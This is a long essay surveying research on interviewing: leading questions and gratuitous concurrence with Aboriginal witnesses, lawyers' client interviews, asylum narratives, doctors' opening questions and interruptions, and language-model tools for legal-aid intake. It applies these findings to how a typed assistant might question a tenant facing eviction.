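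In another case, the answers looked too good to be the suspect's own. Kelvin Condren spent seven years in prison for murder after signing a confession that he said the police had invented. Eades compared the confession with two other records of his speech. Suarez reports that auxiliary verbs, as in "Yes, I did", appeared 31% of the time in the confession, compared with 0% and 1% in the other records. The confession also contained far more exact numbers. Suarez treats this as proof of forgery, which seems too strong for a comparison of three conversations, but it is good evidence that the wording was not Condren's.

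### When the questioner's words become the answer

The linguist Michael Cooke worked as an interpreter with Yolŋu people from north-east Arnhem Land in the Northern Territory, many of whom speak English as a second or later language. *A different story* (Cooke, 1996) compares what an Aboriginal defendant said in a police interview with what she said at her trial. The police interviewed her through questions and answers, without an interpreter, and obtained an incriminating record. At the trial, her lawyer guided her through a narrative, with occasional help from an interpreter. She admitted the killing both times, but the narrative showed that she had been reacting to extreme and continuing violence. The prosecution then replaced the charge of wilful murder with manslaughter.

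The comparison shows that answers can leave out the most important part of a story when nobody asks about it. It doesn't isolate the effect of narrative, because at the trial she also had an interpreter and a friendly questioner.

Cooke also explains how an interviewer can unintentionally put words into someone's mouth. Language learners often build replies out of the other speaker's words, which linguists call *scaffolding*. This makes conversation easier, but it can make a learner's English seem better than it is.

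*Indigenous Interpreting Issues for Courts* (Cooke, 2002) describes an inquest into a police shooting on a remote beach. A Yolŋu man who worked with the police had seen the shooting. When a detective asked him about a distance, he said about 50 miles. The detective suggested yards, then metres, and the man settled on "about 50 metre". He described another distance by pointing out a mound of earth, which someone could have measured, but the detective asked him to put it in cars instead. He said about 40 cars, then agreed when the detective asked if he meant 40 metres. The detectives thought the mound was 30 metres away. A reader who saw only the final figures might conclude that the witness was bad at judging distances, when the detective had supplied the units.

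Another witness at the inquest tried to explain that the dead man had once thrown a wooden spear shaft, with no sharp point, at his brother. The witness's language uses one word for both the wood and the finished spear. The police's lawyer kept asking about "a spear" until the witness said yes. By Cooke's count, four out of five questions that lawyers put to unfriendly witnesses at the inquest were yes/no questions, whether or not the witnesses were Aboriginal. Such questions are useful to a lawyer who already knows what answer they want, but much less useful to someone trying to find out what happened.

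### Interviews that leave more room

*Practical Guidelines for Conducting Investigative Interviews with Aboriginal People*, a 2000 paper by the psychologist Martine Powell in *Current Issues in Criminal Justice*, recommends an alternative. The interviewer should begin by talking at a relaxed pace about something neutral, such as sport or where the person comes from. This puts the person at ease and lets each side get used to how the other speaks. The interviewer should then explain the interview's purpose and rules. For example, the person can say "I don't know", should correct any misunderstanding, and needn't change an answer just because a question is repeated.

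After that, the interviewer names the event and asks for everything the person remembers. While the person talks, the interviewer only nods, waits, says "mmm", or repeats the person's last two or three words. When the person has nothing more to add, the interviewer asks specific questions, which should be as open as possible and use the person's own terms. The interviewer ends by making time for the person's worries and questions and offering further contact.

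Powell did not test these steps on Aboriginal interviewees. Some of the support for them comes from research on children, who gave fuller accounts of abuse when the interviewer had encouraged long answers from the start. The steps also still assume that people tell things in chronological order, because Powell suggests asking the person to start at the beginning and report events in sequence. Someone whose account would naturally start with the most important person, or with the end, has to rearrange it before speaking.

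*Bakmaranhawuy* (Walmsley, Baker and Lowell, 2022) draws on interviews with 20 Yolŋu patients and 10 hospital staff in Darwin. The patients didn't object to questions as such, but they wanted the doctor to get to know them first, partly by learning how they were connected to other people, and to use plain language or an interpreter. They particularly disliked telling the same story to one member of staff after another. One patient thought the staff should be checking the notes.

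The traditional healers these patients knew did not ask questions, so a doctor who asked many could seem not to know the job. The patients and staff also disliked "teach-back", in which a patient repeats medical information in their own words, because it could cause shame. This counts against Powell's recommendation of much the same technique for checking that a suspect understands a police caution. Asking someone to restate a point is probably still better than asking a question they can answer with another yes, but the interviewer needs to make clear that they are testing their own explanation rather than the person. The researchers already knew the Yolŋu participants, and 20 people can't represent all Yolŋu patients.

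*Yarning* is a less formal approach: people exchange stories and information in relaxed conversation. In 2010 Dawn Bessarab and Bridget Ng'andu described how they used it for research. They began with a social yarn about topics such as family and home, then moved to a yarn about the research topic, which had a purpose but let people answer through stories. In 2016 Ivan Lin, Charmaine Green and Bessarab adapted this for clinics. The clinician begins with a social yarn, listens for medical information as the patient tells a health story, and then uses stories or comparisons to explain treatment.

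Researchers have measured fairly little of clinical yarning's effect. In a pilot evaluation that Lin and colleagues published in 2023, health workers rated their own communication skills and confidence more highly after training in the method. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether patients disclosed more or got better treatment.

In the 1970s, Charles Briggs, then a young anthropologist, tried to interview an elderly couple in a Spanish-speaking village in New Mexico about their woodcarving, and often got little more than "Who knows?" Young people there learned from their elders by watching, helping and listening, so a beginner who chose the topics and demanded explanations was behaving oddly. Briggs learned much more after he took up carving with the couple.

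In *Learning How to Ask* (1986), Briggs argued that an interview is a speech event with rules about who chooses the topic, how long an answer should be and what counts as relevant, and that researchers tend to assume everyone knows these rules. He advised researchers to find out how people in a community normally get information from each other before writing any questions, and to interpret each answer together with the question that produced it. On this view, the answer "Who knows?" was partly a comment on the interview, and recording it as ignorance about woodcarving would have been a mistake.

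### How far these findings apply to other people

All this could turn into another set of rules about what Aboriginal people are like. The Queensland Government found noticeable differences between communities only 100 kilometres apart. Many people also use an Aboriginal style with relatives and a mainstream style at work, and assuming they can't is likely to be wrong and patronising.

In 2004, an Australian appeal court decided by two to one that the judge in a manslaughter trial should have let a lawyer put leading questions to an 18-year-old Aboriginal witness from Perth. The judge had stopped the questions and warned the jury about gratuitous concurrence. The appeal judges pointed out that the witness lived in a suburb, had done well at school and spoke no Aboriginal language.

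Eades objects that none of these facts shows how a person learned to use English. It would help more to know who the witness grew up talking to and how much of his life he spent in mainstream schools and workplaces. But two of the judges also cited passages in which he disagreed with the lawyer, sometimes vigorously. That seems better evidence than his address, although a person can firmly reject one accusation and still agree to a string of smaller points.

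Ignoring the differences involves assumptions too. At a 2006 murder trial in New South Wales, the defence argued that telling the jury about Aboriginal uses of English could introduce assumptions that might not fit the witnesses. The judge didn't give the jury that information, but told them that some Aboriginal people had problems understanding or expressing themselves, particularly when English was not their first language. Eades points out that English was the first language of the Aboriginal people in that town, and the remark made any misunderstanding sound like the witnesses' fault.

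Gratuitous concurrence is common beyond Aboriginal Australia. In 2000, Amanda Waterman and colleagues asked young children nonsensical yes-or-no questions, such as whether a jumper is angrier than a tree. Most children answered yes or no. When they were asked nonsensical open questions, such as what bricks eat, they usually said they didn't know or didn't understand. Many of the answers to the yes-or-no questions were "no", so the children were giving the kind of answer the question seemed to require rather than simply agreeing.

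People with intellectual disabilities also tend to say yes when unsure. Powell cites research in which vulnerable witnesses answered either-or questions more accurately than yes/no questions, but linguists advise against using either-or questions with Aboriginal people. So a rewording that helps one group can confuse another. Cooke found that many Aboriginal people who spoke English as a second language used "don't have to" to mean "must not", so "You don't have to answer my questions" could sound to them like an order to keep quiet.

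These people are all in situations where it is hard to say "I don't understand" or "That's not what I meant". An interviewer can make those replies easier without first deciding which group a person belongs to.

### What carries over to typing

Most of the problems with wording also arise in typed conversations. Suppose an assistant asks the tenant with the court paper, "You're going to the hearing on the 20th, aren't you?" A yes could mean that the tenant has arranged to go, or only that going sounds like the right answer. "What are you planning to do on the 20th?" lets the tenant mention that the landlord said not to bother. "Hasn't he fixed the heating?" could get an ambiguous yes even from a fluent speaker, and some people might take "You don't have to bring a lawyer" to mean that lawyers aren't allowed.

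The wording and structure an assistant supplies can also carry over into a person's later account. If the assistant writes, "So you withheld rent because of the heating?", the tenant may agree and go on using the word "withheld". The account then leaves out the lost hours at work, which explain part of the missing rent, and the tenant may repeat this simpler version to a judge. A restatement that keeps both reasons and uses the tenant's own words, such as "kept some back", is less likely to distort the account.

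It is less clear how often people agree gratuitously with a machine. Eades and Cooke studied people talking to police officers and lawyers, who had power over them. A chatbot has no such power, and a user can end the conversation at any time. But someone who believes the assistant knows the law may still defer to it, particularly about what a court will accept.

An assistant has no family or home town to offer in a two-way exchange, and it shouldn't invent them. But it can give information before asking for any. For example, it might tell a tenant that landlords sometimes say there's no need to come to court, and that tenants who stay away can lose their homes, then ask what the landlord has said about the hearing. That gives the tenant a reason for the question, but it also suggests a possible answer, as the lawyer's hint about trouble at the party did.

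Silence changes the most in a typed chat. The assistant normally can't see whether someone is thinking, asking a sister for advice or making dinner. The person can take an hour to reply without anyone jumping in, which removes the most common way of cutting an answer short. But the assistant can't encourage the person to say more by nodding or waiting, because it normally has to reply to every message. The nearest equivalent is a very short reply, such as "Go on, I'm following", which may bring out more than a new question would.

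Many voice systems treat a short pause as the end of a turn, so they can repeat the lawyer's mistake of interrupting a speaker who is still thinking.

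## What has research on lawyers' interviews found?

American law schools have taught much the same way of interviewing clients for decades. In *Rx for Teaching Communication Skills*, the law professor Linda Smith (2018) traces it to a 1977 textbook by David Binder, who taught law, and Susan Price, a psychologist. They called their approach client-centred and argued that clients should make the main decisions, because clients usually know best how a legal solution would affect the rest of their lives. A lawyer who accepts this has to learn more than the legal category of a case.

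### From an open invitation to closed questions

By 2004 Binder and Price had two co-authors, Paul Bergman and Paul Tremblay. Their method had three main stages, which Smith (2008) outlines in *Was It Good for You Too?* In the first, the lawyer asks the client to describe the problem, what they hope will happen, and anything else that worries them. Binder and his co-authors warn lawyers in their textbook not to interrupt at this point, even if the answer is emotional or convoluted.

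In the next stage, the time line, the lawyer explains how the rest of the interview will go, then asks the client to tell the events in order. The lawyer turns to legal theories only after hearing this account. These are the claims or defences that might fit the facts, and the lawyer asks about the topics relevant to each. For each topic, the lawyer uses what the textbook calls a T-funnel, asking open questions first to collect whatever the client remembers, then closed questions to check for details the client hasn't mentioned.

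A lawyer might start by asking the tenant who has the court paper, "What's going on, and what would you like to happen?" The lawyer could begin the time line with "Take me through it from before the rent was short, up to today." The lawyer might ask what the tenant did about the heating, let the tenant finish answering, and then ask, "Did you ever text him about it?" This closed question is useful because the tenant may not realise that a text message could be evidence.

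Like Powell's interview steps, the time line assumes an account in chronological order. The tenant who began with the boy's asthma would have to rearrange that account by date. The tenant who wrote in scraps might need to check a phone or a bank statement to say whether the heating failed before the first short payment. A time line also puts the latest event last, which in this case is the court paper.

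The opening stage reduces both problems because the client can start anywhere and the lawyer may learn about the hearing early. A lawyer who skips this stage and says "Start from the beginning" loses that chance.

### Two interviews about one lawsuit

In 2008 Smith complained that much of this teaching rested on theory. Researchers had produced thousands of works on conversations between doctors and patients, but only a handful on lawyers and clients. Those few studies had mostly discouraging results. In one interview at an Israeli legal-aid office, three quarters of the lawyer's 79 questions were leading or yes/no. In another study, law students interviewed people who wanted a divorce. Only 6% of the students' questions were open, although their teachers had taught them to ask open ones.

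For a closer comparison, Smith gave improvising actors the facts of a closed case and asked them to behave as if the problem were their own. Smith recorded five experienced lawyers, none of whom specialised in employment law, and compared the two who interviewed the employer. The employer ran a small software company with a spouse, and a salesperson who had resigned was suing the couple for unpaid wages.

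| | Lawyer A | Lawyer B |
|---|---|---|
| Client's share of the time | 59% | 45% |
| Interruptions by either person | 15 | 96 |
| Questions and requests | 56 | 109 |
| Leading questions | 5 | 37 |
| Open questions | 8 (14%) | 14 (13%) |
| When the client finished explaining the problem | 2 min 48 s | 9 min 3 s |

The two lawyers asked almost the same share of open questions, so counting them would have missed the difference. Both also opened well. Lawyer B asked the client to say a little about the problem, but interrupted twice to clarify and a third time to ask what the company sold. Then he pursued a theory about unemployment benefits. He learned about the lawsuit only because he asked for a letter and the client handed it over with the court papers attached.

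Lawyer A stayed quiet, even through several pauses of about three seconds. In 2 minutes and 20 seconds, his client told him about the hiring, the slow sales, the resignation, the benefits claim and the lawsuit, and said what he wanted done about it.

The actors' written instructions put the lawsuit and the client's goals before the history, yet both actors began their accounts with the hiring of the salesperson. Evidently, some people recount a problem as a chronological story without being asked. But Smith notes that the actors were probably more articulate than most clients, so it would be risky to expect the same from a frightened tenant.

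The actors' ratings didn't match Smith's judgement. Lawyer B's client felt very confident in him because he seemed to know the law, whereas Lawyer A's client found him "mousey" and thought he could be tougher. The clients were played by different actors, one a woman and one a man, so the ratings may partly reflect the actors' own tastes. Smith also suggests that a client at a first meeting can't tell whether an impressive legal question is relevant to the case. In a 2000 British study by Avrom Sherr, clients rated their lawyers even more highly than the lawyers rated themselves, while experts who watched the recordings thought the interviews were average.

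In *Always Judged*, Smith (2010) analysed an expert lawyer's first meeting with a real client, looking at questions, interruptions, who held the floor and how the lawyer expressed empathy. Smith concluded that the client felt understood rather than judged. A single interview can't show which of these things led the client to feel that way.

### Advice after 42 seconds

Lawyers often have much less time than Smith's actors gave them. *Drinking from a Firehose* (Smith, 2016) studied a free family-law clinic in Utah that saw up to 60 people in two hours. Smith recorded 63 consultations, 20 with lawyers and 43 with law students, and transcribed four of the lawyers'. Smith chose these four as generally successful because the lawyers were specialists and gave correct, fairly comprehensive advice.

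The lawyers began advising after 42 seconds in one consultation, about two and a half minutes in two others, and five and a half minutes in the last. They relied on the clients' forms, court papers and closed questions, and none of them asked the client to tell the whole story. Three of the four clients told parts of it anyway, often while someone else was talking.

A client Smith calls Polly wanted a court to drop a protective order that her former husband had obtained against her. The lawyer found out how old the order was and told her she could ask the court to dismiss it. Polly replied she had already done so and had a court date. He then suggested arguing that nobody needed the order any more. While he looked up her case on his phone, she mentioned that she had spent a year in jail for violating the order. That made the argument much weaker, but he didn't revise his advice.

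He also never asked why she wanted the order dropped. She hadn't seen her children for years, and Smith thinks she may have believed the order was preventing her from seeing them. If so, a different court application might have helped her more.

In another consultation, a father asked whether he had to contribute to his daughter's private school. His lawyers read the divorce papers and told him that he didn't. His girlfriend then explained that the school was a Montessori preschool and might count as day care, for which the papers required him to pay half. The lawyers kept to their answer. Smith criticizes how they handled this new fact more than the missing story.

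The fourth client, Addie, did well without telling a story. She wanted her future husband to adopt her daughter, and her lawyer asked roughly a dozen closed questions about the girl's father before advising her. The father was in jail, had never paid child support, and had seen the child about three times. The consultation lasted less than 16 minutes, and Smith judged it the most thorough of the four. Addie had a clear goal and needed to satisfy a known legal test, so the lawyer could work out in advance which facts mattered. Polly's goal was unclear, and a standard list of questions might not have asked about a year in jail.

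In an exit survey across the clinic, 98.8% of clients who responded said that the interviewer had listened somewhat or very well. Of the four clients whose consultations were transcribed, three rated them as very helpful and the fourth didn't fill in the survey. Client satisfaction seems to be a poor way to find out whether a lawyer missed something.

Smith recommends that a lawyer at such a clinic invite the client to spend about five minutes saying what has been going on. If the client asks for a legal remedy, Smith recommends also asking what they want to change in their life. Smith expects the five minutes to save time later. This is plausible because these clients often interrupted to supply missing facts, but nobody compared consultations with and without the five minutes.

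### What clients say first

Gay Gellhorn, Lynne Robins and Pat Roth brought law and anthropology students together in the 1990s to study interviews with people seeking disability benefits. According to Smith's 2008 summary, clients often said something important in the first few exchanges, but the student interviewers tended to miss it because they took these exchanges for small talk. The clients then kept returning to the same point until someone acknowledged it, which made the interviews longer than necessary.

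Some accounts may also seem circular because the person is repeating a point that the listener hasn't responded to. If the tenant mentions the boy's asthma in three messages in a row, the assistant should check whether it has said anything about the asthma before concluding that the tenant can't stick to the subject.

Clients may state their main concern in writing before the interview starts. Smith (2017), in *Listen Up*, examined four consultations by law students at the same Utah clinic, where clients first filled in a form saying what had happened and how the clinic could help. One woman wrote that her husband had taken the children and wouldn't give them back. The student read the form and asked an open question, and the woman repeated the point within 16 seconds, but the student then focused on the paperwork and procedure of the divorce. In three of the four consultations, the student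 similarly lost sight of the client's main concern. So an open question doesn't help much if the listener is already thinking about something else.

The opening can also leave out the most damaging facts. Polly's form described her as a victim and did not make clear that the protective order was against her. Addie and the father wrote down their goals but not the history behind them. Smith links this to the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the favourable image people try to maintain in front of others. Research on self-disclosure suggests that people think better of someone who reveals something awkward later in a conversation rather than at the start. Clients therefore have good reason to hold such facts back at first, which is a good reason for lawyers to leave time for them before giving advice.

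### Rules and relationships in court

A story can be in order and still omit what a court needs. O'Barr and Conley, in *Litigant Satisfaction Versus Legal Adequacy in Small Claims Court Narratives*, studied 55 trials in North Carolina and Colorado in which people presented their own cases. The relaxed rules let them tell their stories much as they would talk about trouble in everyday life, but they frequently left out essential parts of a legal claim. A tenant, for example, could describe every cold night in detail without saying that the landlord knew the heating had failed. A time line wouldn't necessarily reveal such an omission, so Binder and his co-authors follow it with questions on each topic.

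John Conley and William O'Barr continued the work in their 1990 book *Rules versus Relationships*. They observed 466 cases in informal courts in six cities and transcribed 156 of them. Cahn's *Speaking Differences* (1992) describes their main distinction. Some litigants talked about rules, such as a contract and who had broken it, while others talked about relationships, including how people had treated each other and what a decent neighbour or friend deserved.

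One woman was suing a neighbour over weeds and harassment. When the judge asked how some trees and shrubs came to be removed, she said she had to go back three years, to when the neighbour had returned to the house, and explained who used to look after the hedge. In another case, someone claiming payment for a hospital stay gave the date of admission, the total bill and the amount insurance had covered, then asked for the remaining $940.60. The second account was much closer to what a court could use.

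Most of the 14 judges whom Conley and O'Barr observed also thought mainly in terms of rules, so people who talked about relationships were more likely to face a judge who disagreed with them about what the case was about. One woman won automatically and was furious because she had prepared her story and the judge didn't need to hear it.

In another case, a man had co-signed a loan for a woman's furniture and sued to get the furniture back. The judge asked whether he would accept the overdue payments instead. The woman later told the researchers that he had bought the furniture as a gift and went to court after she turned him down. She had started to tell the judge this, but thought it was too personal. Her account might not have changed the legal result, but without it the judge had little chance of understanding what they were arguing about.

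Conley and O'Barr suggested that gender, race and class affect how people talk, and that people with less control over their lives tend to use the relational style. Cahn praises the book but objects that much of the litigants' talk could fit either category. The objection seems fair, because the woman with the hedge cared about who was entitled to cut it, which is a kind of rule. Practice might also explain how people talk, since someone who collects hospital bills for a living learns what a judge wants to hear. The categories are more useful for noticing what a particular account contains than for sorting people into types.

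### When the institution requires a story

An asylum seeker usually has to convince officials with a personal account, sometimes with few documents to support it. In *Investigating narrative inequality*, Blommaert (2001) studied interviews with African applicants in Belgium. They often told their stories in varieties of European languages that listeners could easily dismiss as "broken". Within the main story, they also told smaller stories full of detail about the places and circumstances they had left, which Blommaert called home narratives.

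Such details can explain why an event was dangerous. A listener in Brussels may need to know which group controls a town to understand why someone with a particular surname took a three-day detour around it. But officials looking for a clear sequence of persecution and flight tended to treat this context as irrelevant.

The applicant also loses control of the story once it is on paper. Officials, interpreters and lawyers may summarise or translate it, and someone who never met the applicant may then look for contradictions between versions. A detail that one official leaves out as irrelevant can later look made up.

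In *Pretextuality and pretextual gaps* (2002), Blommaert and Katrijn Maryns wrote more generally about gaps between what an institution expects people to say and what they are able to say. These gaps have social causes, and the people involved often don't notice them. An official who has always known how to give a statement may not realize that it is a skill, and may mistake the applicant's difficulty for dishonesty.

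An interviewer can hear such a story better by looking for the speaker's own organisation before imposing another. In *Applied ethnopoetics*, Blommaert proposed using a method that scholars had developed for folk tales. It examines how speakers show emphasis and make some parts of a story subordinate to others, much like Gee's analysis of the seven-year-old whose teacher had found her incoherent. The method requires a recording and a lot of patience, so it suits research or a disputed case better than a busy interview room.

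Lawyers usually have to work in the other direction. In *Managing narratives, managing identities*, Jacobs and Maryns (2021) followed a consultation in Flanders where a lawyer and an adviser prepared an Afghan man for his asylum hearing. During the meeting, his account changed from one close to lived experience to the more detached, formal one the institution expected. Jacobs and Maryns conclude that people partly construct credibility together and that applicants therefore need good legal help, so they don't treat the change simply as a distortion. A study of one consultation can't show whether this kind of preparation improves applicants' chances.

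If a lawyer leaves the man's story as he first told it, the man has to work out the official form alone, in front of the person judging him. If the lawyer reshapes it too soon, the new version may lose the details that make it believable, and the man may struggle to explain wording that isn't his, as happened to some of the witnesses Cooke described.

It is probably best for the helper to listen to the account first, in whatever form it comes, and keep a record of it. The helper and the client can then build a second version for the hearing, which the client checks against the first. Putting events in order or adding dates the client remembers changes only the form of the account, but replacing "some men" with "the Taliban" changes the facts, unless the client knows that is who they were.

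The tenant faces a milder version of the same problem. A judge may have only a few minutes for the case, so a short list of dates, payments and requests for repairs would help. An assistant could draft one from any of the four messages after asking about the gaps, but the list would have to include both reasons for the missing rent.

### Language models at intake

Legal-aid organisations already impose their own structure on clients' accounts at intake, because they have to find out whether someone qualifies for help. Staff interviews are expensive, and written forms don't allow for follow-up questions when an answer is unclear. CALI's *Preparing for the Interview*, a chapter in a textbook from a non-profit publisher of law-school materials, now lists chatbots as a third option, noting that clients can start the conversation when it suits them and that a chatbot can ask clarifying questions.

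The number of organisations that do this is harder to establish. In a 2025 survey of 112 people working in legal aid and similar non-profits, run by the software company Everlaw with several partners, 74% said their organisations used AI. That includes any use, such as drafting and summarising, so the share that let a model question new clients may be much lower. The published work on intake consists mainly of prototypes and tests of particular tools.

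In 2024, Quinten Steenhuis and Hannes Westermann described one such tool, which combined fixed rules with a language model to recommend whether an applicant qualified for free legal help. They tested eight models, and the best scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both wrongly accepting people and wrongly rejecting them. The best model also made few wrongful rejections, which matter more than wrongful acceptances because a rejected applicant may not try again. Those models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

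In 2025 Steenhuis tested another system, FETCH, on 419 real requests to a lawyer referral service. It sorted each request by type of legal problem, and could generate follow-up questions when the first description had too little detail. A mistake in this task can make someone miss a deadline. The correct category was among FETCH's top two choices 97% of the time, which suggests that a model can often recognise an eviction case however the tenant describes it.

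Both tests measured whether the system sent people to the right place, which is the main purpose of intake. But a system could correctly classify Polly's case as a protective order without her year in jail or her children ever coming up.

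## What has research on doctors' and nurses' interviews found?

Researchers have often timed medical interviews. In 1984 Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel analysed 74 visits to an inner-city American practice. On average, the doctors listened to a patient's opening statement for 18 seconds before taking over, and only 23% of patients finished their statement. The 18-second figure became famous, but 60 of the visits were with residents, doctors still training in a specialty, and more experienced doctors might have listened for longer.

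In *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (1999), Marvel, Epstein and colleagues found that doctors let patients speak about five seconds longer before interrupting than doctors in an earlier study had. They recorded 264 visits to 29 family doctors, mostly in the United States, who had almost ten years' experience on average. In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (2019), Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed 112 visits from trials of decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments. At a Swiss hospital clinic in 2002, Wolf Langewitz and colleagues instead asked doctors to let 335 patients talk until they had clearly finished, and timed how long the patients spoke.

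| | Time before the doctor interrupted | Time patients took if uninterrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Beckman and Frankel | mean 18 s | none over 150 s |
| Marvel and colleagues | mean 23 s | mean 32 s |
| Langewitz and colleagues | doctors were asked not to interrupt | mean 92 s, median 59 s |
| Singh Ospina and colleagues | median 11 s | median 6 s |

In the last row, the uninterrupted patients typically finished in less time than the doctors took to interrupt the others. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) wrote to the journal to say that the interpretation contradicted itself, but people with little to say usually finish before a doctor can break in, so the uninterrupted group contains more of them. There were only 13 uninterrupted patients, and many had probably just told the doctor that they had no concerns, so we can't tell from their typical time of six seconds how long the interrupted patients would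 have needed.

The Swiss patients probably talked longer because they had been referred to a hospital and had more to explain. Even so, nearly four in five finished within two minutes, so doctors usually needn't worry that an open question will use up the appointment.

Doctors in the 2019 study invited patients to state their concerns in only 49% of primary care visits and 20% of specialist visits. Specialists may ask less often because they feel the referral letter already gives the reason for the visit, but the letter may leave out what the patient is worried about.

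### Did the interruptions do harm?

An early interruption doesn't show that the doctor missed anything. Marvel and colleagues found that patients who finished their opening statements raised 1.30 concerns on average, compared with 1.17 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking patients about their concerns at all seemed to matter more. When the doctor never asked, 34.9% of patients brought up a new concern late in the visit, compared with 14.9% when the doctor did.

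For *Length of patient's monologue* (2004), Rabinowitz, Luzzati and colleagues filmed eight family doctors in Israel for a day. At the start of a second day, they handed the doctors a note asking them not to interrupt until they were satisfied that the patient had finished. Twice as many patients completed their opening statements, and the median statement grew from 15 to 21 seconds. Visits took no longer. The doctors ordered tests and wrote prescriptions about as often as before, so there was no sign that listening longer changed the treatment. The researchers didn't check whether the diagnoses were right, so they could have missed a benefit there.

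The studies also define interruption differently. Marvel and colleagues preferred the word "redirection". They counted "Tell me more about your pain" as a redirection, but not "Tell me more", because a doctor who asks about the pain has chosen a topic before finding out whether the patient has other concerns. This rule penalised some skilled interviewers, who asked about one concern, went back to "Anything else?", and only then turned to closed questions.

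Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues, in *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, counted 2,405 interruptions in 84 Dutch consultations and judged 82.9% of them cooperative. A cooperative interruption helps the speaker, as when a doctor talks over a patient to ask how long a dizzy spell lasts. Changing the subject would count as intrusive. Patients interrupted more often than doctors did. Doctors made the first interruption in just over half of the consultations, after 36 seconds on average, and it was nearly always cooperative.

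Plug and colleagues counted only overlapping speech as an interruption, so they would not have counted it as one if a doctor waited for a pause and then changed the subject. Their results therefore don't mean that Dutch doctors wait twice as long as American ones.

An assistant can easily redirect people, even though it can't talk over a typed message. For instance, it might answer the tenant's first line about the boy's asthma with three questions about his inhaler.

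### Asking about something else

The wording of the opening question affects how much people say. In 2006 John Heritage and Jeffrey Robinson compared doctors' opening questions in about 300 American visits. Patients talked longer and mentioned more symptoms after a general question such as "What can I do for you today?" than after one that asked them to confirm what the doctor already knew, such as "So you've got a cough?" An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could make the same mistake by asking the tenant, "Is this about the heating again?"

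A general question tends to bring out only one concern, so textbooks advise doctors to ask whether there is anything else. Heritage, Robinson and three colleagues suspected that the word "anything" was part of the problem. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so a question with "any" may suggest that the doctor expects the answer to be no.

*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007) tested two ways of asking patients about further concerns. The study involved 20 family doctors and 224 patients, who listed their concerns before the visit. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to ask later patients, after they had presented their main concern, either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else".

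The US agency that funded the trial reports more results in *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*. Among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something else" and 53% to "anything else". In the ordinary visits, 37% of such patients left with a nontrivial concern that nobody had addressed.

In ordinary visits, patients had a 37% chance of leaving with an unmet concern. Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, and its odds ratio of 0.154 implies that the chance fell to roughly 8%. Asking about "anything else" did not differ significantly from ordinary practice. Neither question made visits longer.

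Asking about "something else" doesn't appear to have made patients invent problems, although a question that leans towards yes might produce the empty agreement that Eades described. Neither wording led patients to raise more concerns that were missing from their lists. An empty yes is also easy to notice here, because the person has to name the concern.

The effect did not appear in a British study, *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018). It recruited 320 patients and compared doctors who asked "Are there any other concerns", doctors who asked "Are there some other concerns", and doctors who consulted as usual. The wording made no difference, but there was little room for improvement. Only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising everything they had planned to, and in about half of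 the consultations without a scripted question, patients brought up further concerns themselves. The patients were also unusually confident. More than 80% reported high health literacy, and the study excluded people who weren't fluent in English. The slightly unnatural phrasing of "Are there some other concerns" may also have weakened its effect.

The trials support asking early about further concerns more strongly than they support any particular wording. But saying "something else" takes no extra effort, and it did better in the one trial where patients had much left to say.

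People may also take "other concerns" to mean new ones. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns*, studied 144 filmed visits and found that such questions steered patients away from problems that already had a diagnosis. The tenant might likewise leave out the boy's asthma because he has had it for years. An assistant could ask about "something else, new or old".

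Some doctors ask for a list of the patient's concerns before discussing any of them. Hood-Medland, White and colleagues (2021), in *Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits*, classified the openings of 83 visits by patients who were taking opioids for long-term pain. In one type, the doctor asked a broad question, heard the first topic, and set it aside to find out what else the patient wanted to discuss. This could help a patient with six things to discuss, but a patient who has just said they are doing badly might feel dismissed. The doctor should at least acknowledge the first topic before asking for the next.

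### An invitation that did not work

Doctors ask few open questions. In *Modes of Interaction in Naturally Occurring Medical Encounters With General Practitioners* (2021), Lian, Nettleton and colleagues counted direct questions about current symptoms in 212 English consultations and found that only 436 of almost 2,000 were open. One woman answered 21 questions, most of them closed, at the start of her appointment. She didn't ask about her blood tests until nearly 11 minutes in, less than a minute before she left.

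But patients often answered the open questions in two to five words too. Lian and colleagues think patients learn to be brief because doctors control the conversation. If so, an occasional open question may not show patients that a longer answer is welcome.

Professionals in a Swedish trial phoned people on sick leave with common mental disorders, such as depression, and encouraged them to tell their own stories. Cederberg, Fors and colleagues (2022), in *The interactive work of narrative elicitation in person‐centred care*, used conversation analysis to study 11 of these calls, made by two nurses and a physiotherapist. The calls lasted between 23 and 62 minutes, and one call could contain several ways of producing an account.

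Sometimes the patient told the story with little prompting. A nurse asked one woman how she was doing, and the woman asked whether that meant now or the whole period. The nurse said that either was fine, so the woman started from the beginning. Two months earlier she had felt that she couldn't take any more. A friend had just died, she was having memory lapses, and she stopped work. The nurse said little more than "mm-hm" while the woman told her story, which ended with her first day back at work, the day before the interview.

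The same nurse had much more difficulty with a male patient. She again began with "How are you doing?", which could have been either a greeting or a medical question. He hesitated and said he was doing pretty good that day. She asked him what "pretty good" was like. He waited almost four seconds, breathed out loudly, and said he felt optimistic. The nurse said "mm-hm" and let him continue. After more pauses he added that he felt sort of happy, and then that he felt he was contributing something. Then he tried to sum up, saying that overall he felt pretty good but had been sleeping very badly and was tired.

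His sleep was the first problem he had mentioned. The nurse asked whether he meant last night, he said yes, and neither said any more about it. She asked how he was doing compared with the recent past. He said it varied but had got better overall.

Then she asked whether he knew what had made him feel better, or whether he had done something in particular. This question got the most informative answers in the extract. He said he was trying to value life more, he and his psychiatrist had changed the dose of his medication, and he had started exercising. But the nurse soon asked him again to describe how he was doing right now. After another long pause he said, "Well like I said", and repeated that it varied from day to day.

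The nurse followed common interviewing advice by inviting him to describe his experience, making encouraging noises and waiting. He seems to have understood her and answered accurately, but he never told a story. Cederberg and colleagues suggest that he may not have wanted to reveal more than necessary, and warn that pursuing a narrative can conflict with respect for a patient's privacy. He may also have had no story to tell, because he felt fairly well.

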